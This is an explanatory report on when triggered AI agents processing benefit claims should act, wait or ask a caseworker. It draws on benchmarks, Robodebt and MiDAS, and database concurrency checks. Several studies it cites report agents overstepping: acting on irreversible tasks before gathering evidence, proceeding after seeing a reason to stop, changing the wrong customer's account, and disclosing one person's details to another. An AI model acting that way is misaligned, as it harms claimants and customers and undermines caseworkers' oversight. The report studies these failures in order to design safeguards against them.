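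Costs also change over time. Horvitz noted that failing to help costs more as a user becomes rushed, which lowers the threshold for acting. Fu and colleagues kept their costs fixed but acknowledged that the cost of missed help rises near a deadline. For the council, the cost of waiting grows with each payment. If the 50 units for a missed suspension represent a month of overpaid benefit, one day's delay costs less than 2 units, and its expected cost at p = 0.3 is about 0.5. Asking costs 5. Waiting a day before asking is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-ten chance that something, such as the caseworker's note, will make the question unnecessary in that time.

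Waiting only works if the agent returns to the matter. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out postponed tasks at the right moment during a simulated week while busy with something else. Across eight language models in eight configurations, the best F1 score was 65%, from an agent using GPT-5.4. Case software has had reliable timers for decades, so the software should store the date and start a new run on that date.

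The cost of asking isn't fixed either, and it rises above 5 units when a caseworker already has 200 questions waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer itself or ask a person whose attention is limited. Its best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. That number rises with the fee for submitting a question. The agent asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. While the person is unavailable, the agent can keep searching if another attempt is worthwhile. The council's agent should likewise check the payment type and read the recent notes before it takes up a caseworker's time.

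Finally, reviewers make mistakes. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that can ask a person why an action failed. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong repair and 3 for a question, the robot should ask when its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is also 10, the robot should never ask.

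For the council, suppose that reviewers give the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. The expected loss from asking is then A plus 5% of the loss from each possible mistake, and the range in which the agent should ask about suspension shrinks from 0.10–0.99 to about 0.41–0.98. Most of the change is at the lower end, because every request to suspend a benefit gives someone a chance to approve it wrongly. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is now about 23 from asking and 15 from waiting, which reverses the earlier advice for version 17. The agent would do better to ask an open question, such as "What is this payment?", than to request approval for a suspension that it thinks is probably wrong.

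### What tests of timing have found

The small program that Liu and colleagues paired with desktop assistants is a graph model. They built it because a language model used as the trigger takes computing time at every check, even when the assistant stays silent, and must read text descriptions of activity that already has a structure. Each event on a user's desktop is a point in the graph, as is each file, application, web address or search involved. Links connect each event to these items and to the events before and after it. A small neural network uses the links to estimate the probability that help is warranted and to rank the relevant items. If the probability is at least 0.5, a language model uses the recent history and the ranked items to write a suggestion.

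The researchers used ProactiveAgent, a benchmark of recorded and simulated desktop activity, to test the same graph model paired with 14 language models, six of which appear here. A separate model, trained on human judgements, classifies each suggestion as acceptable or not. Precision here is the share of suggestions classified as acceptable.

| Language model | Precision alone | Precision with graph model | Recall alone | Recall with graph model |
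| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 57% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 54% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43% | 59% | 52% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 63% | 71% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 63% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 68% | 86% | 98% |

Precision rose for all 14 models, and F1 rose by an average of 16.7 points. Better timing accounted for only a small part of this, and knowing what the user was working on seems to have mattered more. When Liu and colleagues kept the ranked items but called the language model at every event, average F1 fell by 3.2 points. Replacing the ranked items with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. Some of the improvement also came from a tighter prompt, which by itself raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 26% to 55%. Adding the graph model raised it to 72%.

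The graph model also fired on about four in five events, as calculated from the rates Liu and colleagues give for two groups of events, although only about a quarter of events required a suggestion. The benchmark is lenient about unneeded suggestions, since it rules out every suggestion for only about 14% of events. In a direct comparison, the graph model scored an event that needed help above one that didn't 74% of the time, against 67% for the best language-model trigger. It took 11 milliseconds per event, while the language models took at least 40. But those language models had at most eight billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show that a graph model would beat a frontier model at deciding when to make a suggestion.

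These levels of precision are tolerable for suggestions because the user can ignore a bad one. Even the best combination in the table produced an unwanted suggestion about one time in three. If an agent suspended benefits with 68% precision, the average expected cost would be about 160 per suspension, compared with 5 for asking. The threshold of 0.99 is stricter than requiring 99% precision, because it applies to each case, while precision is an average that can hide weaker cases. For filing notices, the same 68% precision gives an average cost of about 0.6, so nobody needs to review them.

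*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happened between versions 17 and 18, where a reason to act appeared and then went away, which desktop help doesn't test. In one example, a user leaves a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things and later mentions having arrived. The model should bring up the cello without being asked. The benchmark has 1,265 tasks built from 488 scenarios in everyday life and programming. In some tasks, the user makes another request at the crucial moment. In others, the problem has already gone away, for example because the user has restored a security setting, so the model should say nothing.

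| Model | Problem still present | Still present, with another request | Problem already resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% |

The figures are the share of tasks that each model handled correctly. More reasoning made GPT-5.2 better at noticing live problems but hardly changed its tendency to raise resolved ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that highly proactive models fall into a habit of always reminding. Newer models may have lost this habit, but an agent that had it would be badly suited to a record in which a caseworker has already explained the payment. If 100 out of 1,000 notices needed action and the other 900 were already settled, an agent with GPT-5.2's error rates at high reasoning would act on 98 of the first group and about 505 of the second, so only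 16% of its actions would be right. Real settled cases are probably easier than the benchmark's, which its designers made to catch false alarms, but the calculation shows why a test with only live problems is misleading.

A model can also have the relevant fact and fail to use it. In conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT-4o answered direct questions about the earlier fact with at least 98% accuracy, but its success at raising the fact unprompted fell from over 90% in the shortest versions to under 40% in the longest. On tasks that involve tracking a situation, GPT-4.1 caught 57% of live problems when the user only mentioned the fact and all of them when the user also asked for a reminder, although its accuracy on resolved problems fell from 82% to 73%. The council could apply this by requiring the agent to answer a specific question, such as "Has anyone already explained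 this payment?", before it proposes anything.

There is much less evidence from work that resembles a benefit claim. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of language-model agents in healthcare, published between October 2023 and June 2025. They classed about 92% as having no event-triggered activation, including any that claimed it without giving a procedure or an evaluation. About 98% had no means of detecting and correcting a decline in performance over time. Some later studies may have filled the gap, but a council could hardly take its value of p from this literature, since nearly all of these agents started work only when somebody asked them to.

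## Incomplete and misread records

The expected-cost rule assumes that the agent knows enough about a case to estimate whether an action is right. Case records often lack the necessary information. Version 17 of the housing-benefit record, for example, doesn't show why the employer paid the £2,400, so an agent could read it correctly and still be wrong to suspend the benefit.

### Five faults

A record can mislead an agent in five ways, and they need different remedies.

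| Fault | Example | What could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact never recorded | The claimant phones to explain the redundancy pay, and nobody writes a note | Asking the claimant or the caseworker |
| A fact recorded elsewhere | The redundancy letter is in the claimant's council-tax file | Searching that file |
| A false entry | The employer types £2,400 instead of £240 | A payslip or bank statement |
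| An entry attached to the wrong person | The payment went to another tenant with the same name | Comparing dates of birth |
| A correct entry misread | The agent takes a single payment for a monthly wage | Checking the type of payment and the period it covers |

An agent can't easily tell a fact that nobody recorded from one that is in another file, because both produce an empty search. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions about real hospital patients, whose data followed FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. One question was how many times a patient had ostomy output (waste that leaves the body through a surgical opening) since a given date. The agent searched the list of procedures, found no match and answered 0. The correct answer was 68, but the hospital had stored these measurements as observations. The best agent in the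 study answered only half of the questions correctly, though its model, o4-mini, is now old.

An agent can also misread records that it has successfully retrieved. In another of these questions, the agent fetched the right prescriptions but looked for the drug's name in the wrong field, so it counted none when there was one. Sometimes the agent makes an error of judgement. *PhysicianBench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved a patient's diagnosis of secondary adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency that originates in the pituitary system. The agent overruled the diagnosis because of one raised laboratory value, decided that she had the primary form of the disease, and recommended a drug that she didn't need and that can cause high blood pressure. More searching would have found the 68 measurements, but in this case the agent had already retrieved the right diagnosis.

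### When a missing entry counts as "no"

If an airline's timetable shows no flight at noon, a passenger can conclude that there isn't one, because the airline lists all its flights. The passenger is making the closed-world assumption, that anything not recorded is false. Under the open-world assumption, anything not recorded is unknown. The agent that answered 0 made the closed-world assumption about a list that was never meant to hold the measurements.

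It is easy to read too much into a gap in a case record. One of the council's triggers fires if 14 days pass after a letter and the record contains no reply. The claimant might be ignoring the council, but they might also be in hospital and not have seen the letter, or it might have gone to an old address. A reply might be waiting in the council's scanning queue or filed under another claim. The record looks the same in every case and shows only that the council has not recorded a reply. The trigger is safe because it only creates a task for a caseworker. Suspending the benefit instead would treat the lack of a recorded reply as evidence against the claimant.

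Banning the closed-world assumption altogether would also be a mistake. In about 24% of Lee and colleagues' questions, the correct answer was that no matching data existed, and an agent that never accepted an empty result would get all of these wrong. The council would do better to mark which parts of the record are supposed to be complete, and let the agent draw conclusions from a gap only in those parts. Its payment ledger, for example, should list every payment it has made, so a missing payment means that the council didn't pay. But nobody can assume that the record includes every incoming letter, every phone call or all of a claimant's reasons.

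### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two governments have acted on misread records at a very large scale. In Australia, the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which did not produce accurate results as the department used it. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Professor Whiteford, who analysed the data for the inquiry, explained that the department averaged a person's income over the financial year and based the "debt" on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while receiving payments.

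Say someone earns £12,000 in the first six months of the year and nothing in the next six. They claim benefit only in the second half and truthfully report no income. A year has 26 fortnights, so their average income is £12,000 ÷ 26, or about £462 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income per fortnight | £923 | £0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | £462 | £462 |
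| Income reported to the department | No claim | £0 |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | £462 a fortnight, £6,000 in all |

If an invented rule cut the benefit by 50p for every pound of income above £150 a fortnight, averaging would show an overpayment of (£462 − £150) × 0.5, or about £156 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, a person who owes nothing would appear to owe £2,025. The annual total and every report of no income were correct. The error was using a yearly figure to determine income in a particular fortnight. Whiteford also pointed out, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, that averaging suits people with stable earnings and is particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

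The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government then announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records. Robodebt spread real earnings over months when there were none, whereas the council's agent could make the opposite error by reading a single £2,400 payment as a monthly wage and crediting the claimant with £28,800 a year.

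Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system handled a case without staff. The software flagged a discrepancy, generated a questionnaire for the claimant, and then used logic trees (chains of fixed yes-or-no rules) to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud. It could then intercept tax refunds and take money from wages. A later appeal judgment, available from FindLaw, adds that failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, which means MiDAS applied the closed-world assumption to missing replies.

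The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 70% overall. The 93% figure that often appears in accounts of MiDAS comes from an interim review of only some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

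In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The software had inferred intent from a discrepancy. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks of the claim, which is much the same error as Robodebt's. The two reversal rates don't measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency may have sent investigators different kinds of cases. But the 44% error rate shows that adding a human reviewer is not enough if the reviewer works from the same poor record.

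Both systems applied fixed rules rather than using a language-model agent. A modern agent could read a redundancy letter that those rules would have ignored, but only if the letter is in the record and the agent looks for it. The agent would still have the same gaps in its data, and it could repeat a mistake just as quickly. Its mistakes may also be harder to correct. Critics of Robodebt could show that a single formula was wrong, but a language model might treat £2,400 as a monthly wage in one case and a lump sum in the next, so the council would have to compare many runs to find the pattern.

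### Whether current models notice

Models are good at recognising an unsupported action when given the facts, but much worse at gathering the facts themselves. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents 656 test cases in areas including customer service, legal and financial work, and healthcare. In some, the model saw a proposed action and only had to choose to allow, block or defer it. The best set-ups got 97.7% of these right. In the others, the agent had to look up records with tools and then act or hold back, and it passed only if it had established every required fact first. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, at 67.2%. Three set-ups correctly judged at least 95% of one group of cases when shown the proposed action, but succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to look up the records and decide whether to act.

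Most of the failures came before the action. When a case called for a single action, agents acted before they had all the evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs where they attempted one. Once agents had the evidence, nine of the ten set-ups carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time. When the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs. For the council, this would mean an agent closing a claim with "no action needed" without opening the caseworker's notes.

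Lin and colleagues then removed one decisive record from 43 cases and reran three of the set-ups, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents acted less often than before, but still did so in about half of the runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the missing record, so few of these failures came from not looking. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of the three. Oddly, the agents acted less often when the requester falsely said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number of runs with an action fell from 23 to 6, 20 to 10 and 23 to 6, out of 43 each. The agents were apparently more alert to a statement they couldn't confirm than to a missing record alone. A triggered run has no requester to make such a statement, so an agent that starts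 on its own may be more likely to act despite a missing record.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can say when a health record doesn't contain the answer. It used 750 cases from the anonymised records of a US hospital. Agents searched each patient's record and answered yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". In one scenario, the agent had to decide from the level of a substance in the blood whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. One sufficiently high reading could justify a yes, but a no required at least two readings without such a rise, because a single normal reading might have missed the peak. If the record had only one normal reading, the right answer was "lack of data".

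The 16 systems chose the right answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. All of them were more likely to give a definite answer when the record didn't support one than to hold back when it did. When Chatrath and colleagues counted only correct answers reached without a forbidden shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code, scores fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. The reference answers are imperfect because a panel of three models produced most of them. Clinicians agreed with the panel on 64 of the 70 cases they checked. But two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases agreed on only 80% of them, so the best system's 76% may be closer to the practical ceiling than it looks.

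Contradictory records are harder still. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should complete the task, and in the other a single change means that it should stop or ask. One task called for a briefing on a document that was supposed to be the approved 2024 version, but the file's own details gave 2024 and the official register gave 2025. An agent scored only if it handled both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing would earn nothing. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The average for tasks with conflicting evidence was 28%, the lowest of the eight categories. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, the agent had seen that reason and carried on.

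None of these three studies covers the latest models, and there are signs of rapid improvement. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 earlier agents with three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. In one set of tasks, the user asked for an irreversible action when two records matched the request equally well, such as cancelling the flight of "Sophia Silva" when two passengers had that name. The agent should have asked which one the user meant. The researchers varied what the search showed and measured how often the agent went ahead.

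| What the search showed | Earlier agents | Three newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One match, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match and a note that others might exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newer models made no mistakes when the search listed or counted the second record. When the search gave no sign of a second record, they acted nearly every time, just as they did when only one record matched. Zhao and colleagues proved that no improvement in the model can fix this. If everything the agent is allowed to read looks the same whether one record matches or two, then any agent, even one that chooses at random, is equally likely to act before asking a question in both cases. It could still ask every time, including when only one record matches.

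Some tools that connect agents to other software cap the number of results they return. In the researchers' sample, about two in five of these tools gave no sign that more records existed. To measure the harm, the researchers took 87 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop and added a second customer with the same name and postcode. The shop's search returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose it was. Two newer models changed the wrong account in about a fifth.

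### Defences and their limits

A warning in the instructions did little in Lin and colleagues' tests, so defences built into the record and the ordinary software around the agent are more promising.

One is a list of required facts for each action. Lin and colleagues state the principle as a condition: an action is supported only if every fact on its list was established beforehand, for that particular person or item. Reading that one charge was $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of another, even if they turn out to be equal. For the council, a list might look like this:

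```
action     suspend the benefit
requires   the type of payment
           the period it covers
           the recipient's identity, matched on two details
           the claimant's explanation, or proof that the letter arrived

action     file the notice
requires   the notice number
           the claim number
```

At version 17, the software would find the type of payment missing and block the suspension, but the agent could still file the notice. Some evidence suggests that a list works better than a general instruction to be thorough. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models that check clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. Asked whether anything was missing, the models did little better than chance, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Detection recovered when the check first listed the facts the note should contain. But a list covers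 only what its designer foresaw. Lin and colleagues used their lists for marking and hid them from the agents, so their results don't show how many errors a list would prevent. An agent told to fill in the type of payment could also guess "wages", so the software should accept an entry only if it comes from a document or a person.

The record also needs an explicit value for "unknown". An empty field could mean that the answer is no, that nobody has asked, that the council has asked and is waiting, or that the document is illegible. Each of these calls for a different next step, so each should have its own value. CliniCARE-Bench similarly has two "don't know" answers, one for cases that lack evidence, which more data could settle, and one for ambiguous cases, which need an expert.

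An "unknown" value can still get lost later. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, a comparison with an empty field is neither true nor false, so the query leaves out that row. A trigger that requires average monthly income above £1,500 would therefore skip every claim with no average on record, and nobody would notice the missed reviews. The condition has to test for unknown values separately and specify where those claims go. Agents also have to use "unknown" when it applies. Chatrath and colleagues offered it to every agent, and all of the agents still gave too many definite answers. Staff may instead overuse it, since "unknown" is the quickest way to finish a form.

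Attaching a source and a date to each fact makes some misreadings visible. "Income: £2,400" could be mistaken for a monthly income, whereas "£2,400, one payment, paid on 3 March, reported by the employer" is clearly a single payment. It also helps to separate what a document contains from what an agent inferred. If one agent writes "earns £2,400 a month" into the record without a source, the next will probably treat it as a fact. However, a source shows only where an entry came from, so an employer's typing error can still have a valid source and date. A citation can also be genuine but irrelevant, which is why Chatrath and colleagues check separately whether the agent retrieved the record it cites and whether that record supports the claim. A date shows when an entry was true, but not whether it has changed since the agent read it.

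The council can require a second source for actions that would harm the claimant. How much this helps depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose 2% of the amounts in the payroll feed are wrong. If bank statements are also wrong 2% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in only 0.04% of cases. But the employer also supplies the tax authority's figure, so if the software counts that record as the second source, both will still be wrong in about 2% of cases.

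Checking a second source takes time and may require the claimant to produce documents. The two sources will also sometimes disagree. Models handled conflicting evidence badly in the AgentAbstain tests, so ordinary software should compare the two values and pass any mismatch to a caseworker, rather than letting the agent decide which to believe. Even when two sources agree, they may not contain the information needed. A bank statement would confirm that the claimant received £2,400 but would not show whether the payment will recur.

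### Matching people in stages

Further evidence about a payment helps only if it concerns the right person or company. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records refer to the same person, company or thing. Conventional software does this by comparing pairs of records. *AgenticER* (2026) proposes using an agent that plans and runs a search, updates its assessment based on the result, and repeats this until its decision is stable. This makes sense when the first two records contain too little information to decide.

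But the agent's first guess influences what it searches for next. If it already believes that a payment belongs to the claimant Maria Jones, it will search for Maria Jones, and much of what it finds will seem to fit. Beránek (2026), in *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, calls this apparent verification. Beránek proposes separating the evidence that an agent may use in its reasoning from the evidence that can justify a lasting change to somebody's identity in the record. Applied to the payroll notice, the stages would be roughly these:

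1. The notice arrives and goes into quarantine, where software looks for conflicts with existing evidence.
2. If the software finds none, the agent may use the notice as "unverified" evidence, for example to plan a search.
3. The software works out what must be true before anyone attaches the payment to the claim, such as "the person paid and the claimant are the same person". The agent can't substitute an easier test.
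4. A separate process, outside the agent's control, decides whether each piece of evidence supports that particular statement.
5. The software attaches the payment only if the evidence is sufficient, no conflict remains and the record hasn't changed in the meantime.

If the evidence establishes that two records belong to different people, the software rejects the match. If the evidence is too thin or a conflict is unresolved, the software returns `UNKNOWN_EVIDENCE`, which postpones the change without declaring the match false. The same standard applies to separating records that someone merged earlier, because undoing a merge doesn't prove that the records belong to different people.

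Two of Beránek's rules deal with evidence that looks stronger than it is. Under the first, several documents don't count as independent support if their recorded history leads back to one origin. In Beránek's example, a mistaken guess leads an agent to search a trade directory and a news index, and all three items it finds derive from the same promotional announcement. Under the second, a matching identifier counts only if the dates also fit, because an organisation might give one firm's supplier number to an unrelated firm a few years later. An employer could also reuse payroll numbers when staff leave, so the council should check the dates of employment as well as the number.

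Nobody has built or tested the design. Beránek acknowledges that it can't detect an unrecorded shared origin and would accept a false statement from a source the council has chosen to trust. Strict matching will also delay some correct matches, for instance when a claimant has married and moved house. That delay is tolerable for an adverse action, but it could also hold up a notice that would increase someone's benefit.

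A simpler check has better evidence behind it. In the simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues tried several replacements for the search that returned only the first match. Listing every match led to fewer changes to the wrong account, but agents often read both customers' profiles and revealed one person's details to the other. Hiding part of each address nearly eliminated the wrong changes, but the agent still read out the other customer's street name in almost two thirds of the conversations where it could, while asking which address was right. The best version asked for the customer's street and returned no account until the answer matched. This ruled out wrong changes as long as the customer answered truthfully, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when only one customer had that name.

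The street check does not prove identity, because anybody who knows the address can pass it. It also requires a customer to be present to answer. When a payroll notice arrives at three in the morning, the agent has nobody to ask, so the feed has to supply a second detail, such as a date of birth. If it doesn't, the agent should leave the notice unattached for a caseworker. If the agent instead wrote to the claimant to ask about a payment of £2,400, and the notice belonged to a different Maria Jones, the letter would disclose one person's income to another.

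## Records that change while the agent works

An agent can attach the payment to the right claimant, read every document in the file, and still act on information that is out of date. In the housing-benefit case, this could happen in just over a minute (the times are invented):

| Time | What happens | Current version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the record and finds an unexplained payment of £2,400 | 17 |
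| 10:00:40 | A caseworker saves a note that the payment was one-off redundancy pay | 18 |
| 10:01:10 | The agent suspends the benefit because of what it read at 10:00:00 | 18 |

Suppose the council has no list of required facts to stop the suspension. The caseworker has supplied the missing explanation in time, but the agent never sees it.

### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) defines it for agents as reading or validating something in one step and acting on it in a later step, assuming that nothing has changed in between. For a triggered agent, the gap includes the time the model spends reasoning and calling other tools, and any wait for a person's approval.

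Ordinary automation can fail this way too. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes an outage in October 2025. Several copies of a program were applying plans to the address records that customers' software uses to find DynamoDB, a database service. Each copy checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached the main address, another copy had applied a newer plan there, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, leaving the service with no addresses in the affected region. Each update was a transaction, so no record was ever half-written, but the check took place outside the transaction and its result was out of date by the time of the write.

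Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated bank accounts, travel bookings and office software. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks involved reading something and later relying on it not having changed. This figure counts opportunities for error and doesn't show how often the information would actually change between those two steps.

They also tried three defences on an agent using GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model answers and 14% of those the agent planned itself. The third defence merged the two tools in a pair into one, which cut the average delay between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 by removing the model's chance to think about what it had just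 read. It would therefore suit an agent that looks up an address and sends a form there better than one that has to interpret a payment.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate web pages, which is how an agent might have to use old case software. In each of the 14 cases, the researchers changed the page while the agent was deciding what to do. In one, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked. Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three passed the five cases where only the layout changed, because they select a button by its identity rather than its position on the screen, but failed the other nine.

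Jiang and colleagues then added defences to one of the agents that had failed every test. Warning it in the prompt about page changes made no measurable difference. A program that monitored the page and cancelled the action after any relevant change prevented every failure in ten runs of each case. Browsers have no command that checks the page and clicks at once, so the page could still change in the 0.13 seconds or so between the two, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. The program can also stop the agent for harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement.

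### Checking inside the write

A database can ensure that the agent doesn't act on an outdated version of the data stored in it. One method is to lock the record at 10:00:00 so that nobody else can edit it until the agent finishes. But then the caseworker can't save the note about redundancy pay, which the agent needs to see.

Optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981, lets everyone read and edit freely without a long lock. At each write, the database checks whether the writer's information is still current. If it isn't, the database refuses the write and the writer has to start again. The method is called "optimistic" because it assumes such conflicts are rare enough to deal with when they occur.

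The test has to be part of the write itself. If the software re-reads the record at 10:01:10, finds nothing new, and then sends a separate command to suspend the benefit, the caseworker might save the note between the two commands. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) forced a harmful change into that gap, and re-reading let through every unsafe action, just as having no check did. When changes came at random times, re-reading let unsafe actions through in at most 0.2% of attempts, while in one busy test 66% of unchecked actions were unsafe. Re-reading therefore removes most of the risk, and a test inside the write removes the rest. That test typically took less than a fifth of a millisecond, so there is little reason not to use it where the database supports it.

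There are two kinds of test. A version check blocks the action if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. A predicate check blocks it only if one of its stated safety conditions no longer holds. For the suspension, they might look like this:

```
version check
  update  claim 4471
  set     status = "suspended"
  where   version = 17

predicate check
  update  claim 4471
  set     status = "suspended"
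  where   status = "in payment"
  and     payment_explained = "no"

after either check
  if the database changed nothing, refuse the action
  and give the agent the current record
```

The database evaluates the "where" lines and makes the change as one indivisible step, so no other write can come between them.

Both checks stop the suspension at version 18 if the caseworker's note sets the field `payment_explained` to "yes". Suppose the agent then reads version 18 and decides to send the claimant a letter asking when the job ended. The predicate check for that letter requires an open claim with no leaving date on record. Before the agent can send it, the software adds the audit entry that creates version 19.

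| Version the agent read | Current version | Proposed action | Version check | Predicate check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 18 | Suspend the benefit | Blocks | Blocks: the payment has an explanation |
| 17 | 19 | Suspend the benefit | Blocks | Blocks: the payment has an explanation |
| 18 | 19 | Ask when the job ended | Blocks | Allows: the audit entry affects neither condition |

The predicate check looks better here, but it relies on the caseworker filling in a field. If the caseworker only typed a sentence into the notes, `payment_explained` would still be "no" and the suspension would go ahead, whereas the version check would block it. The council could tell staff always to set the field, but people forget. It would be safer to add a condition that nobody has written a note since the agent read the record. This is a version check on the notes alone, so it would catch the caseworker's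 explanation and ignore the audit entry.

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) formally distinguishes the two kinds of check. Its strict standard requires every value the agent used to be unchanged when the action takes effect. Its weaker standard certifies the action again against current data and policy, without claiming that the agent's original reasoning still holds. A predicate check meets only the weaker standard, because it shows that the action is still allowed but not that the agent would still choose it after seeing the new record.

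Some case software already supports version checks. Microsoft's *Perform conditional operations using the Web API* explains that the Dataverse database returns a version tag with every record, which a program can send back with its change. However, the check runs only if the program requests it. Microsoft says that developers can turn it on only through the programming interface, not in the web forms, and that some tables don't support it. A council should therefore ask its supplier whether the agent uses the check, since it may not do so even if the database supports it.

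### The cost of blocking harmless changes

Zheng and colleagues measured how much useful work each check prevents. They used sixteen operations on computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. For each operation, they paired changes that made the action unsafe with changes that left it safe. One operation promotes a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of some data the official one. The snapshot's record starts at version 17. A failed validation creates version 18 and makes the promotion unsafe. An audit update also creates version 18, but the promotion is still safe. A monitoring note stored elsewhere in the database leaves the snapshot's record at version 17.

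The researchers compared version and predicate checks with a global check, which blocks the action if anything in the database has changed. They ran scripted tests on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with 3,520 decisions for each method. Of these, 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless change and 320 no change.

| Method | Harmful changes that led to an unsafe action | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completion, all decisions |
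| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 100% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Re-read, then write separately | 100% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global check | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% comes from the design of the test. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 affected the same record as the action, and the version check blocked the action every time. The other 320 were elsewhere, and the check blocked no actions in those cases. A predicate check can't make an action safe after a harmful change, but the safe-completion scoring counts any correct final result, even if another program produced it, for example by restarting the job first.

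In a second test, sixteen programs made changes at random times while agents paused for 0.3 seconds before acting. The version check unnecessarily blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. At the 70% setting, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the predicate check, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the global check.

For a council, an unnecessary block usually means running the agent again, so the amount of repeated work depends on how often the record changes and how long a run takes. If changes arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average, there is an 18% chance that the record will change during a two-minute run, and the agent needs about 1.2 attempts on average. For a 30-minute run, the chance is 95% and the agent needs about 20 attempts. Most benefit claims change much less often than this, and many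 go for weeks without a change. But triggers fire just after something has happened to a claim, when other people are also most likely to be working on it.

Two agents can also keep blocking each other if each one's write makes the other's information out of date. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for agents that share files. To deal with this problem, the system briefly reserves a file for an agent after refusing that agent's write.

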